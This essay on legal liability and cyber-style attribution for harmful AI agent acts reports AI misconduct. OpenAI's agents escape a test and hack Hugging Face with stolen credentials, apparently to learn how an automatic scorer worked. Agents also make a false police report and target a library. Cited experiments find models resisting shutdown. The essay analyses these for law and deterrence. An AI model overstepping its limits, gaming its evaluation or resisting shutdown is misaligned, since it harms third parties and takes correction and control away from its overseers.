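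OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to target it alone for a problem that all the major AI developers had found, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Evidence that other developers had the same problem could help OpenAI argue that it took ordinary care. But courts can find a whole industry careless, as a US appeals court did in 1932 with tugboat owners who hadn't fitted working radios.

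Four nonprofits had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents including the attempt on the University of New Mexico's library, which its sources attribute to OpenAI's agents, and a false report to Philadelphia police, which they attribute to an Anthropic model. Like *Sindell*, the suit joins several companies as defendants, but these incidents already have a named source, and the plaintiffs want orders against each company's practices rather than a share of damages. The complaint treats the absence of human control as part of the wrong rather than an excuse for it.

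Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, and asked for an injunction in the same case in September. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* quotes his allegation that dozens of hacks took place "without the Defendants' knowledge". That allegation supports an accusation of poor supervision, but it is hard to reconcile with LASST's claim that OpenAI's staff knew or chose not to know. Other state attorneys general are investigating, and the Federal Trade Commission has confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies.

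### Agents from several companies

OpenAI filled every role in the Hugging Face attack, so these suits won't test how the law handles work shared between companies. Srinivasan argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that existing rules will fail in such cases unless the law requires better records. In her example, company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's agent, and the combination causes harm.

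She finds a problem with each of the obvious doctrines. Product law treats components as fixed parts that a manufacturer chose, but here one agent picked the others while the system was running. *Respondeat superior* requires someone to have authorised the act, and no human chose this combination. Joint liability could work, but the victim would have to show that each company contributed, and most systems don't record what passed between the agents.

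Srinivasan also complains that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defence. On its wording, all three do, since each developed or used AI. The statute's real gap is that it doesn't divide the damages among them.

She proposes three legal requirements:

- A record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer.
- A verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer.
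- A rule for dividing liability, such as joint liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

The case for compulsory records is strong, because companies that expect to be sued have little reason to keep evidence against themselves. But records of every handoff would contain a lot of private data, and deployers with something to hide wouldn't keep them. The suggested presumption could also pick the wrong party. If a deployer gives reckless instructions to a well-designed coordinating agent, the presumption would initially fall on the agent's developer. Naming only the developer in each record would make the same mistake, since the victim often can't find the deployer.

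### Making the agent a legal unit

Srinivasan wants to trace agents' acts back to companies. Arbel and colleagues agree, but argue that the law should also be able to act on agents directly, because an owner may be bankrupt or abroad, or may have taken every reasonable precaution. When a shop worker commits a violent crime, the law can punish the worker as well as the shop, and they think it needs the same option for agents.

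To use that option, a court has to know what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna takes the blame for whatever Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each is happy when either succeeds, only punishing both will work. Copies of one model pose the same problem. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told that no other copy existed, which suggests that what should count as one agent can depend on how an agent treats its copies.

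They propose a new kind of company rather than a theoretical answer. Agents would run this algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", and identifiable people would own it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would list its owners, its digital keys and the limits on what each agent may do, such as a $10,000 cap on commitments. The law would eventually require agents to use an A-corp for significant public actions and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

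The registry would connect an agent's acts to a person. The A-corp's property is supposed to give those running it a reason to avoid paying damages and to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since agents need money and computing power to achieve anything. Badly run A-corps would go broke. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals, so the law could deter them.

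They answer several objections. Some critics say they treat software as human. They reply that agents only need to change their behaviour when costs change, whether or not the agents feel anything. Others worry that an agent could behave well until it had enough resources to turn on people. They reply that courts can at least see and seize an A-corp's property, whereas agents without a legal route to resources would gather them in secret. Their reply is weaker when critics fear that A-corps would come to control much of the economy. It relies on people voting to tax and regulate A-corps, but great wealth can buy influence over governments.

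The certificate also suits contracts better than crimes. An act without a certificate wouldn't legally be the A-corp's, which helps a bank decide whether to accept a loan application. But an agent breaking into a server has no reason to present one, and the Hugging Face agents used stolen credentials. Arbel and colleagues want registration to be compulsory because agents may lie and accident victims have no chance to check a certificate. Even then, a victim could trace an attack to an A-corp with no assets, and its owners might owe nothing if they couldn't reasonably have prevented the harm.

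### What states answer for

International law has long dealt with whether one party is responsible for the acts of another that it equipped but didn't fully direct. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, private people's conduct counts as a state's own if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Judges have disagreed about how much control is required.

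In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels. It didn't attribute the rebels' violations of the laws of war to the United States, because attribution required *effective control* of the operations in which the violations occurred. In the *Tadić* case (1999), the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted *overall control* for organised armed groups. Under that test, a state had to support the group and help plan its military activity, but didn't have to direct each operation. The International Court of Justice rejected this looser test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

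| Link | For a state | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | It ordered the act | The deployer's prompt asks for the act |
| Effective control | It directed the operation in which the act occurred | Someone directs the run in which the act occurs |
| Overall control | It supports an organised group and helps to plan its activity | One party sets up a team of agents and chooses its goals and tools |

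A developer that trains a model and sells access to it resembles a state that trains and arms a militia, and neither test would make the developer responsible for MJ Rathbun's post on that basis alone. The deployer would probably not be responsible under effective control either, if the agent acted without orders. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI had chosen the agents' task and ran the machines they started from, which looks like overall control. Whether it had effective control is harder to judge, because that depends on whether the relevant operation was the test or the attack. The Commission's commentary on Article 8 offers guidance similar to Weil's bouncer example, by distinguishing unauthorised conduct that was incidental to the mission from conduct that clearly went beyond it.

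The comparison with a militia is limited because a militia's members can stand trial themselves, as Duško Tadić did, while an AI agent can't. A strict control test for developers would therefore leave more victims with no one to hold responsible. A host can also read an agent's logs and cut off its model within seconds, which is more power than most states have over a militia. The developer of an open-weight model has almost no such power once people have downloaded the model.

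These rules also separate a company's acts from its government's. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents into an Australian government system in June wasn't an act of the United States unless US officials had instructed or controlled it. But a state can be responsible for its own failure to prevent harm. In 2007, the International Court of Justice didn't attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Serbia, but found that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent it. Similarly, California's case against OpenAI is mainly about how the company tested and monitored its agents, so California could win without proving that anyone at OpenAI controlled the attack.

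## Attribution in cyber conflict and its effect on deterrence

California could sue OpenAI because its courts have jurisdiction over the company. A government can rarely sue the foreign hackers who attack its networks, so it has to decide for itself who was responsible, how sure it is and whether to respond. Its decision also affects later attacks, because hackers who expect the victim to blame somebody else have less reason to hold back.

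### How investigators attribute a cyber operation

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a way of reducing uncertainty at three levels, rather than a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. These levels also fit the intrusion into Hugging Face.

| Level | Question | Main evidence | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | How did the intruder get in? | Malware, logs, the servers that controlled the attack | Exposed credentials, and code that ran on production servers |
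| Operational | How did the attack work as a whole, and what kind of attacker was it? | Technical findings combined with other intelligence | A swarm of short-lived sandboxes, apparently built on a security research tool |
| Strategic | Who was responsible, and why? | Motive, political context and judgement | OpenAI's agents, probably trying to learn how an automatic scorer worked |

Hugging Face could answer many of the technical and operational questions from its own logs within days, but not the strategic one. Rid and Buchanan expect this loss of certainty as analysts move from technical questions to political ones. Even a long log that proves which flaw an intruder used won't prove the motive.

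Investigators don't always work through the levels in order. An alert about odd traffic usually starts an inquiry, but an informant or a political crisis may lead officials to suspect an operation before any alert. How far an investigation goes depends largely on the damage. A company that has lost nothing obvious may repair the breach without trying to identify the intruder.

Because certainty varies, intelligence agencies state how confident they are in each judgement. In January 2017, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) published a joint assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. All three had high confidence that President Putin had ordered an influence campaign. The CIA and FBI also had high confidence that he had wanted to help Donald Trump win, but the NSA had only moderate confidence. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on DseWiki could have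 reported their findings the same way, with high confidence that the agents ran on OpenAI's models and moderate confidence that OpenAI had deployed them.

Confidence also depends on what Rid and Buchanan call "aperture", the range of sources that investigators can use. A government may have informants and intercepted messages as well as the malware that a private company sees. But it often can't publish those sources, so outsiders have to trust its conclusion. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) reports that experts doubted that North Korea was behind the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures until the FBI provided more evidence. Anthropic met similar doubts when it attributed an espionage campaign to the Chinese state.

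Deciding whether to accuse an attacker publicly is separate from identifying it. An accusation may make the attackers abandon an operation or change their methods, which can protect other targets but may make investigators lose a trail they were following. A victim that accuses a state and then does nothing may also look weak. Edwards and colleagues think this is why Syria didn't blame Israel for destroying a Syrian nuclear facility under construction. Still, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff argues that investigators have attributed a lot of the significant cyber activity, contrary to the usual view. Companies do some of this work, but the Stimson Center (2025) points out that only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically, and it regards deterrence as mainly a question of political resolve.

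### The false flag in Olympic Destroyer

Hackers attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, the day of the opening ceremony. Their malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, wiped files and shut down computers. Within days, research teams had found features they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

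Some of these clues were weak. Cisco Talos, a security research group, notes that unrelated hackers may take code from the same source, and that some copy another group's features to mislead analysts. The Rich header, a small record that Microsoft's programming tools add to most of the programs they build, looked like a much stronger clue. It lists the tools that produced the program's components. The security company Kaspersky found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in malware from Lazarus, a group that many investigators link to North Korea. According to SecurityWeek, no other files in Kaspersky's database matched.

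Kaspersky exposed the forgery by comparing the header with the program it was supposed to describe:

1. The researchers decoded the header, which listed tools from Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product released in 1998.
2. They examined the program. It referred to a Windows file that didn't exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it contained start-up code specific to Visual Studio 2010.
3. They built a nearly identical program in Visual Studio 2010 and got a completely different header.

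Someone had therefore copied the header from Lazarus's malware. The researchers also found a version of the wiper that the attackers seem to have built less than two hours after they attacked hotels in Pyeongchang. This version no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting a computer down, and its header appeared genuine. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

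The researchers had been suspicious from the start because the match seemed too perfect. Their suspicion was reasonable, since a perfect match is likely both if Lazarus wrote the malware and if somebody skilled wanted to frame Lazarus. The match therefore does little to separate the two explanations, and only a check that the forger hadn't prepared for could distinguish them.

Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus without identifying the real attackers. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called their identity "still an open question", but noted that they had used some of the same methods as Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. US officials told the Washington Post that month that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, was responsible. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks.

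An exposed forgery doesn't fully clear the group it points to. A state can escape blame by pretending that someone has framed it, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky note in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020).

### Hiding behind a more aggressive attacker

Baliga and colleagues use a game-theoretic model with one defender and any number of possible attackers to work out how uncertain attribution affects deterrence.

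1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack. It knows how much it would gain, and decides whether to go ahead.
2. The defender sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence about whether an attack happened and who was responsible.
3. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

The signal is "noisy", meaning that it can mislead the defender in three ways:

- **False alarm.** In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt on its voter database. Hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party had been running a test.
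- **Detection failure.** Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage while the Stuxnet worm was damaging their nuclear centrifuges.
- **Misidentification.** In 1998, US investigators attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Retaliation costs an attacker 1, and retaliating against an innocent party costs the defender 1. Retaliating against the right attacker gives the defender a benefit y, which is less than 1, perhaps by stopping an ongoing attack or discouraging others. Retaliating against a suspect is therefore worthwhile if

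y > 1 − P(suspect is guilty | signal)

If y is 0.5, the defender retaliates only when it is more than 50% sure who attacked. A potential attacker attacks if its gain from attacking is greater than the resulting increase in its risk of retaliation.

Suppose an attack has certainly happened and there are three suspects. From their past behaviour, the defender thinks there is a 50% chance that A did it, and a 25% chance each for B and C. The evidence points to the true attacker 70% of the time and to each of the others 15% of the time. If it points to B, the probability that B is guilty is

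(0.25 × 0.7) ÷ (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.15) = 0.61

If A starts to attack four times as often while B and C behave as before, the priors become 80%, 10% and 10%, and the same evidence now gives a higher probability that A was responsible.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original priors | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| After evidence pointing to B | 26% | 61% | 13% |
| Priors once A is more aggressive | 80% | 10% | 10% |
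| After the same evidence | 59% | 34% | 7% |

With y at 0.5, the defender would originally have retaliated against B. Now it retaliates against A, even though the evidence points to B. B's chance of being punished for an attack has fallen from 70% to zero, even though B's behaviour hasn't changed. The evidence would have to point to the true attacker about 82% of the time to raise the probability of B's guilt back to 50%.

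B now has a good reason to attack more often, and so does C. The model's main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, because their attacks are more likely to be blamed on it. This escalation is limited because suspicion depends on how often each party attacks relative to the others. As B attacks more, it becomes more suspect again, and the model always settles at a single equilibrium.

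Governments that plan deterrence one adversary at a time can miss this effect. US defence strategy in 2018 focused on Russia and China. Baliga and colleagues warn that ignoring smaller attackers encourages them, which makes Russia and China less suspect and gives both new opportunities to attack.

They also use the model to predict whom an attacker will imitate. The best candidate to impersonate is aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify and easy to imitate. They cite Olympic Destroyer as an example, since the Sony hack had already made North Korea an obvious suspect. The fake header shows that the attackers wanted cover, but not that they would have held back without it, so the case only partly supports the model.

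### When better attribution backfires

In this model, only some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms does, and so does detecting more attacks, provided the defender can identify the newly detected attackers as well as it identifies the others. Detecting an attack without being confident enough to punish anyone can be worse than missing it, because the unexplained attack makes other cases harder to interpret.

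Other improvements in attribution lead to more attacks. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, the United States sometimes sees signs that an attack came from North Korean servers. It gains from retaliating only if it is more than 50% sure who attacked, and North Korea's gain from an attack is a third of the harm it would suffer from retaliation. The United States then learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds the code in just a quarter of North Korean attacks.

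| | Before | After learning about the code |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack leaves only the server evidence | 75% | 50% |
| Chance that an attack also reveals the code | 0% | 25% |
| Chance of the same server evidence without an attack | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of retaliation on the server evidence alone | 67% | 33% |
| Chance that North Korea attacks | 25% | 33% |

The code is conclusive when investigators find it. When they don't, they are more willing to dismiss the server evidence as a false alarm, because a real North Korean attack might well have contained the code. North Korea benefits from that doubt in the half of its attacks that leave only the server evidence.

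On the same figures, partial improvement in finding the code makes an attack more likely, with the chance rising towards 37.5%. Once the United States finds the code in more than a third of attacks, certain retaliation in those cases means an attacker can expect to lose by attacking, and the attacks stop.

In a different example, Iran starts to notice Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but they look like Saudi ones. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate when an attack looks Saudi, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. The extra Saudi attacks make Iran less sure that attacks that look Israeli came from Israel, and it stops retaliating altogether. Israel goes from attacking at 80% of its opportunities to 100%, and Saudi Arabia from 50% to 100%.

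These small invented cases show what can happen, but not how often. They also assume that attackers know what the defender can detect. This assumption matters because a secret improvement in detection can only help the defender.

A defender can do better still by committing to a policy in advance, though not by threatening to retaliate harder after every attack. In one example, the defender retaliates half the time after both its clearest evidence and weaker evidence without commitment. With commitment, it retaliates 75% of the time after the clearest evidence and never after the weaker evidence. The strong threat deters so many attacks that the weaker evidence is now more likely to be a false alarm. Acquiring a milder penalty can backfire, because the defender may be tempted to use it whenever attribution is uncertain instead of retaliating severely, and attackers will take that into account.

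### When an accusation is worth making

In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender that identifies its attacker can always hurt it. Edwards and colleagues drop that assumption in their "blame game", which has one attacker and one victim. The attacker may or may not be vulnerable to blame, for instance through sanctions or a counterattack. The victim either knows whether the attacker is vulnerable or has to guess.

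A victim that blames a vulnerable attacker gains g. If the attacker turns out not to be vulnerable, a victim that was guessing pays C, perhaps in lost reputation. Staying silent costs it n, perhaps through public anger. Blame is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

v* = (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

Suppose C is 8, n is 2 and g is 4. The victim should blame the attacker if it is more than 50% sure that doing so will hurt the attacker. If public anger then raises n to 5, the threshold falls to 25%, although the evidence is the same. Public pressure can thus push a government into an accusation it would otherwise have considered too risky.

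The attacker compares its gain from the attack, G, with its loss from being blamed, l. An attacker that isn't vulnerable to blame always attacks, however good the victim's attribution is. A vulnerable attacker that expects to be blamed attacks only if G is greater than l. If it thinks the victim wouldn't accuse it on a guess, it refrains only if it thinks the probability that the victim knows more than it appears to is greater than G ÷ l.

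Edwards and colleagues conclude that tolerating an attack can be rational. When China halted exports of rare earths to Japan to get a detained fishing captain released, Japan didn't accuse China directly, presumably because Japan had no good way to punish it. They also claim that a victim rarely benefits from better attribution, but their own results don't quite support this. A vulnerable attacker counting on the victim's ignorance would stop if it learned that the victim could identify it, as long as the harm from being blamed would outweigh its gain from the attack.

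Rid and Buchanan distrust this style of analysis, warning that "abstraction can conceal a lack of insight". They cite an earlier paper on cyber conflict co-written by Robert Axelrod, who also helped to devise the blame game. Edwards and colleagues accept that officials would struggle to put numbers on any of these quantities. Their formula is more useful for reminding officials what to ask before making an accusation than for calculating the answer.

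### Threats that nobody can check

Governments also try to deter attacks by advertising their ability to retaliate. A nuclear power can test a missile, but a state that demonstrates a secret software flaw gives its adversaries the chance to fix it. In *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) ask whether a claim that any state could make and nobody can verify will deter anyone. They published a journal version in 2022 as *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*.

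Their model has one attacker and one defender. The defender's ability to retaliate is either high or low, and only the defender knows which. The defender announces its ability, truthfully or not, and the attacker then decides whether to attack. The defender sees imperfect evidence of an attack and decides whether to retaliate. A defender with high ability does more damage when it retaliates and gains more from retaliating correctly.

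They begin with a version in which everyone knows the defender's ability. If retaliation would hurt the attacker enough, the chance of an attack is

π₂w ÷ (π₁r + π₂w)

Here π₁ is the chance that the defender sees signs of an attack when there is one, and π₂ is the chance that it sees them when there isn't. The defender gains r from a correct retaliation and loses w from a mistaken one. If π₁ is 0.8, π₂ is 0.1, r is 0.5 and w is 1, the chance of an attack is 20%. Halving the false-alarm rate, π₂, reduces the chance of an attack to 11%, consistent with Baliga and colleagues' finding that fewer false alarms always help.

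When only the defender knows its ability, its announcements can't be both fully honest and always believed, because a weak defender that was always believed would claim to be strong. Announcements may be so unreliable that the attacker learns nothing from them. Under some conditions, though, a defender whose announcements are partly truthful deters attacks.

Under other conditions, the defender gains by using its announcements to encourage attacks, which Welburn and colleagues call "anti-deterrence". If attacks are more common, the defender makes fewer mistaken retaliations, and it can steer the attacks towards times when it is strong. This result holds mathematically for certain payoffs, but it isn't evidence that any government behaves this way. It does show that fewer attacks don't always leave the defender better off.

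### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

AI agents also make it easy to deny responsibility for an attack. MJ Rathbun's deployer could deny ordering the attack on Shambaugh, much as a state can deny directing hackers who act in its interests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked through other people's accounts, as human intruders often do.

False flags also complicate attributing an AI agent's actions, and they are probably easier to create than in cyber conflict. Forging a Rich header took expertise, while anyone can type "OpenAIResearcher" as a username. If the prediction about impersonation is right, OpenAI is now an attractive company to imitate because its agents are notorious.

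But an AI agent can also leave a false clue that nobody planted, such as the wrong name for its maker. Kaspersky could infer from the fake header that someone meant to deceive investigators, whereas a false name in an agent's posts may be an error.

A deeper difference is that the attacker in all three models chooses to attack, whereas a company whose agents break out of a test does not. OpenAI took days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Threats can't deter an attack that the company didn't choose, so they can only influence earlier decisions, such as how securely to contain a test and how closely to watch it.

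Pollution may therefore be a closer comparison than cyber conflict. Baliga and colleagues mention it as another use for their model, since a regulator may be able to measure pollution without knowing which company caused it. Factory owners rarely intend to pollute a river, but they decide how much to spend on preventing it. The model's main result then still applies, but more weakly. If one AI company is notorious for escaped agents, other companies will attract less suspicion when their own agents escape, so they have less reason to pay for containment. This assumes that companies consider their chances of being caught, and those that don't expect an escape may not.

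An AI company may sincerely deny an attack because it doesn't know that its agents carried it out, whereas a state that directed an attack knows that its denial is false. The company's denial is therefore weak evidence until it has searched its records.

Those records give investigators a major advantage that they lack in most cyber cases. In the example with three suspects, B's probability of guilt fell to 34% because A had become so aggressive. Suppose B is a company that hosts its own agents, and that a search of its records would find a match 90% of the time if B were guilty and 1% of the time if it weren't. A match would raise the probability from 34% to 98%, even with A that aggressive. Access to a host's records may therefore strengthen deterrence more than better ways of guessing the source from outside.

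The North Korean example is a reason to make that access broad. If investigators come to expect a match in a host's records, they will tend to take an empty search as a sign of innocence. That would help deployers who run models on their own computers, and any company that searches its customers' sessions but not its own tests. In the model, the harm arises when conclusive evidence is available in only a minority of cases, so a scheme that covered only a few willing hosts could be worse than it looks.

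The comparison with cyber conflict is weakest on whom to punish. A state that sponsors hackers usually chooses their targets and benefits from the results. An AI developer whose customer misuses a model has typically done neither, so punishing the developer for the customer's decision is closer to retaliating against the wrong party.

An example from Edwards and colleagues suggests when it could make sense to hold one party responsible for another's attacks. In 2008, after Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, Israel warned Hamas, which governed the territory, that it would hold Hamas responsible for any further attacks. Hamas has usually restrained the group since. The threat could work because Hamas could control the attackers and had something to lose. A host can suspend an account, so penalising a host that ignores warnings about an account could have a similar effect. The developer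 of an open-weight model can't recall the copies that people have downloaded, so penalising the developer after an attack would not stop the next one.

"The blame game" warns that identifying who is responsible is useless without some means of punishing them. This also applies to AI agents, but mainly when the deployer is anonymous or abroad. Large AI companies have customers, assets and offices, which make them vulnerable to blame. Hosts can also punish deployers directly by cutting off their accounts, so governments have less of a monopoly on punishment than they do in the Stimson Center's account of cyber conflict.

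However, all three models assume that a victim gains something by retaliating against the right party. Hugging Face had a public admission from OpenAI and still hasn't sued. If victims would rather avoid the expense of a lawsuit or keep a business relationship, the threat has to come from regulators and state attorneys general.

The advice about commitment may be the most useful to regulators. They could announce heavy penalties for cases in which a host's records match the victim's evidence, and promise only an investigation when the only evidence is a username or a writing style. A regulator that punished companies on weak evidence would sometimes punish the wrong one, and would give others a reason to plant such evidence. The penalties would also have to cover companies that failed to monitor their agents, because a company liable only for what it knew its agents were doing could reduce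 its risk by not monitoring them.

An escaped AI agent could set off a conflict between states, which is a greater danger than any penalty regime accounts for. Edwards and colleagues show that an accident or a third party can end a peace between two states if the victim is confident enough to blame its rival and the rival then has reason to strike back. An agent that escapes during a company's test could cause such an accident, and the company might not know about it in time to explain.

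## Reading intent in war: signals, accidents and the evidence from wargames

Suppose an AI company's agent escapes from a test and shuts down part of another country's power grid. Investigators trace it within a day, and company records confirm that the agent was the company's. The victim's government still has to decide whether the company's government ordered the attack, someone at the company did, or nobody intended it. The logs and network addresses that identified the agent can't settle this, because they would look much the same in all three cases.

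*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) distinguishes deliberate escalation from three unintended kinds. The paper is about nuclear-armed states, so the examples in this table are invented ones about AI agents.

| Kind of escalation | What happens | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A state knowingly crosses a line that its rival considers important | A government tells an agent to disable a power grid |
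| Inadvertent | A state does something it considers harmless, but its rival doesn't | An agent sent to gather information probes a network that also carries nuclear commands |
| Accidental | A system fails, or someone uses it wrongly or without permission | An agent breaks out of a test and damages a foreign network |
| Catalytic | A third party's act sets two rivals against each other | A criminal hijacks one country's agent and makes it attack another country |

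These kinds can overlap. In one of Johnson's examples, a third party attacks a state's nuclear command system under a false flag, and the state takes this for the start of a rival's nuclear strike. If the state then strikes first, its decision is deliberate but based on a mistake. A faulty AI system can also contribute to several kinds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says a failure could cause an accident, give leaders bad information, or make them doubt their own defences so much that they escalate on purpose.

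### Signals that cost something

A government can issue a denial whether or not it is true, so a denial is weak evidence. *Costly signals* are more informative because they have consequences that a party without the intent they express wouldn't accept. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds in the 1990s. Leaders can *tie their hands* by making a public promise that they would suffer for breaking, or *sink costs* by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilising an army.

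Suppose that mobilising costs a state 5 and would make its rival give up a disputed territory. A state that values the territory at 10 gains by mobilising, while one that values it at 3 would lose. A rival that sees the army mobilise therefore learns that the state values the territory highly. Without such signals, each side may misjudge what the other is willing to fight for, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* notes that this can lead to war.

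In CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe four kinds of costly signal and apply them to AI policy. The last column of this table adds an example for a company whose agent has attacked someone.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Imbrie and colleagues' example | After an agent's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | Promising publicly to let outsiders read the agent's records |
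| Sunk costs | At the start | Building test facilities | Abandoning the test and the work that went into it |
| Installment costs | In the future | Sustained checks on AI systems | Letting inspectors watch later tests |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may recover some of the money | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily | Rebuilding the test system so that staff can monitor it better |

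By this standard, OpenAI's best evidence about its intentions towards Hugging Face was the agents' written reasoning, not its public statement. OpenAI let three outsiders read that reasoning, which a company that had ordered the attack would have had good reason to keep private. The signal would have been stronger if OpenAI hadn't chosen which dates the outsiders could examine.

Imbrie and colleagues warn that signals can be unintentional and that companies may see costs differently than governments do. Private companies lead much of the work on AI, and their interests may conflict with those of their home countries. A foreign government could therefore misread a company's test as a show of force, or a company's apology as official policy.

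### What delegation does to a signal

Handing a decision to a machine can make a threat more credible, because a leader who has automated retaliation can't easily back down. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats may have gained credibility because they reduced human control. Automation also creates a risk of accidental launch. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, nuclear powers agree for now that this risk outweighs any benefit from automating a retaliatory launch.

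However, delegation also makes each act less informative about the owner's intent. In the mobilisation example, suppose the rival starts out 30% sure that the state cares enough to fight, and that a state that cares mobilises 80% of the time. If a state that doesn't care would never mobilise, seeing the army move makes the rival certain. Now suppose software controls mobilisation and triggers it by mistake in 10% of crises where the state doesn't care. The rival should then be only 77% sure. If the software makes that mistake 40% of the time, the figure drops to 46%.

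The owner's choice to delegate may still show intent when the machine's later acts don't. A government that lets a weapon fire on its own has accepted a risk, and a rival that can see the weapon's setting can draw conclusions from that choice. With AI agents, the equivalent evidence is in the deployer's instructions and permissions, which outsiders rarely see.

### Wargames with autonomous weapons

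A wargame by RAND, a US policy research organisation, suggests that people do use autonomy to send signals. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, reports that players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of those systems also led to escalation that the players hadn't intended, which could look like a deliberate signal.

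Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. This was one exploratory game, so it shows how autonomy could cause a crisis to escalate but not how often it would. The game had no second version for comparison, so it was not a controlled test of attribution or intent.

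Erik Lin-Greenberg's drone wargames compared crises in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone. He varied what the players had lost, not who was responsible or whether they had meant it. Still, the result is encouraging for AI incidents in which nobody dies, because a victim that feels less pressure to retaliate has more time to establish what happened.

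In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran two games with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a crisis in which the players' country, Green, had to defend an ally against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. They gave one group an estimate of how much AI Purple used and told the other that this was unknown. Everything else was the same, and Purple's moves followed a script that grew steadily more aggressive.

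In the first round, the two groups' choices didn't differ significantly, and more than 60% of players in each combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. With about 15 players in each group, a study of a yes-or-no choice has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about as large as 50% of one group choosing yes and 93% of the other.

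Players in both games always knew who had attacked, and intent came up only in discussion. Some players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region, but worried that Purple's automated warning systems might not distinguish a show of resolve from preparations for an attack. They expected direct talks between leaders to reduce that risk. The group that didn't know how much AI Purple used wanted more diplomatic contact, which is a reasonable response to uncertainty about how a rival's automated systems will interpret a move.

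### How certainty about the attacker affects retaliation

Surveys have tested attribution more directly. In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) asked members of the public whether they would support retaliation for an attack. They varied whether the attack was cyber or physical, how much harm it did, how certain the attribution was, and when the attribution came. Support was high whatever the scale of the attack. The certainty and timing of the attribution, which they call the attack's covertness, mattered most.

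In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) asked 2,025 people in the United States to choose between pairs of scenarios. In one pair described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence sources might be 70% certain that China was responsible for an attack, or 40% certain that Britain was. People were less supportive of retaliation when certainty was lower, but the size of the effect depended on the suspect and on the respondent's party. Uncertainty reduced support most when the suspect was an ally, because people were readier to give allies the benefit of the doubt.

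Some of this difference may be a mistake. If intelligence sources are 70% certain that China was responsible, their figure should already reflect China's past behaviour. Someone who then adds their own suspicion of China counts the same evidence twice. This double counting would make it even easier for an attacker to hide behind a notorious state than formal models of deterrence predict. But people may also have a good reason to want more certainty before punishing an ally, because a mistake could destroy a valuable relationship.

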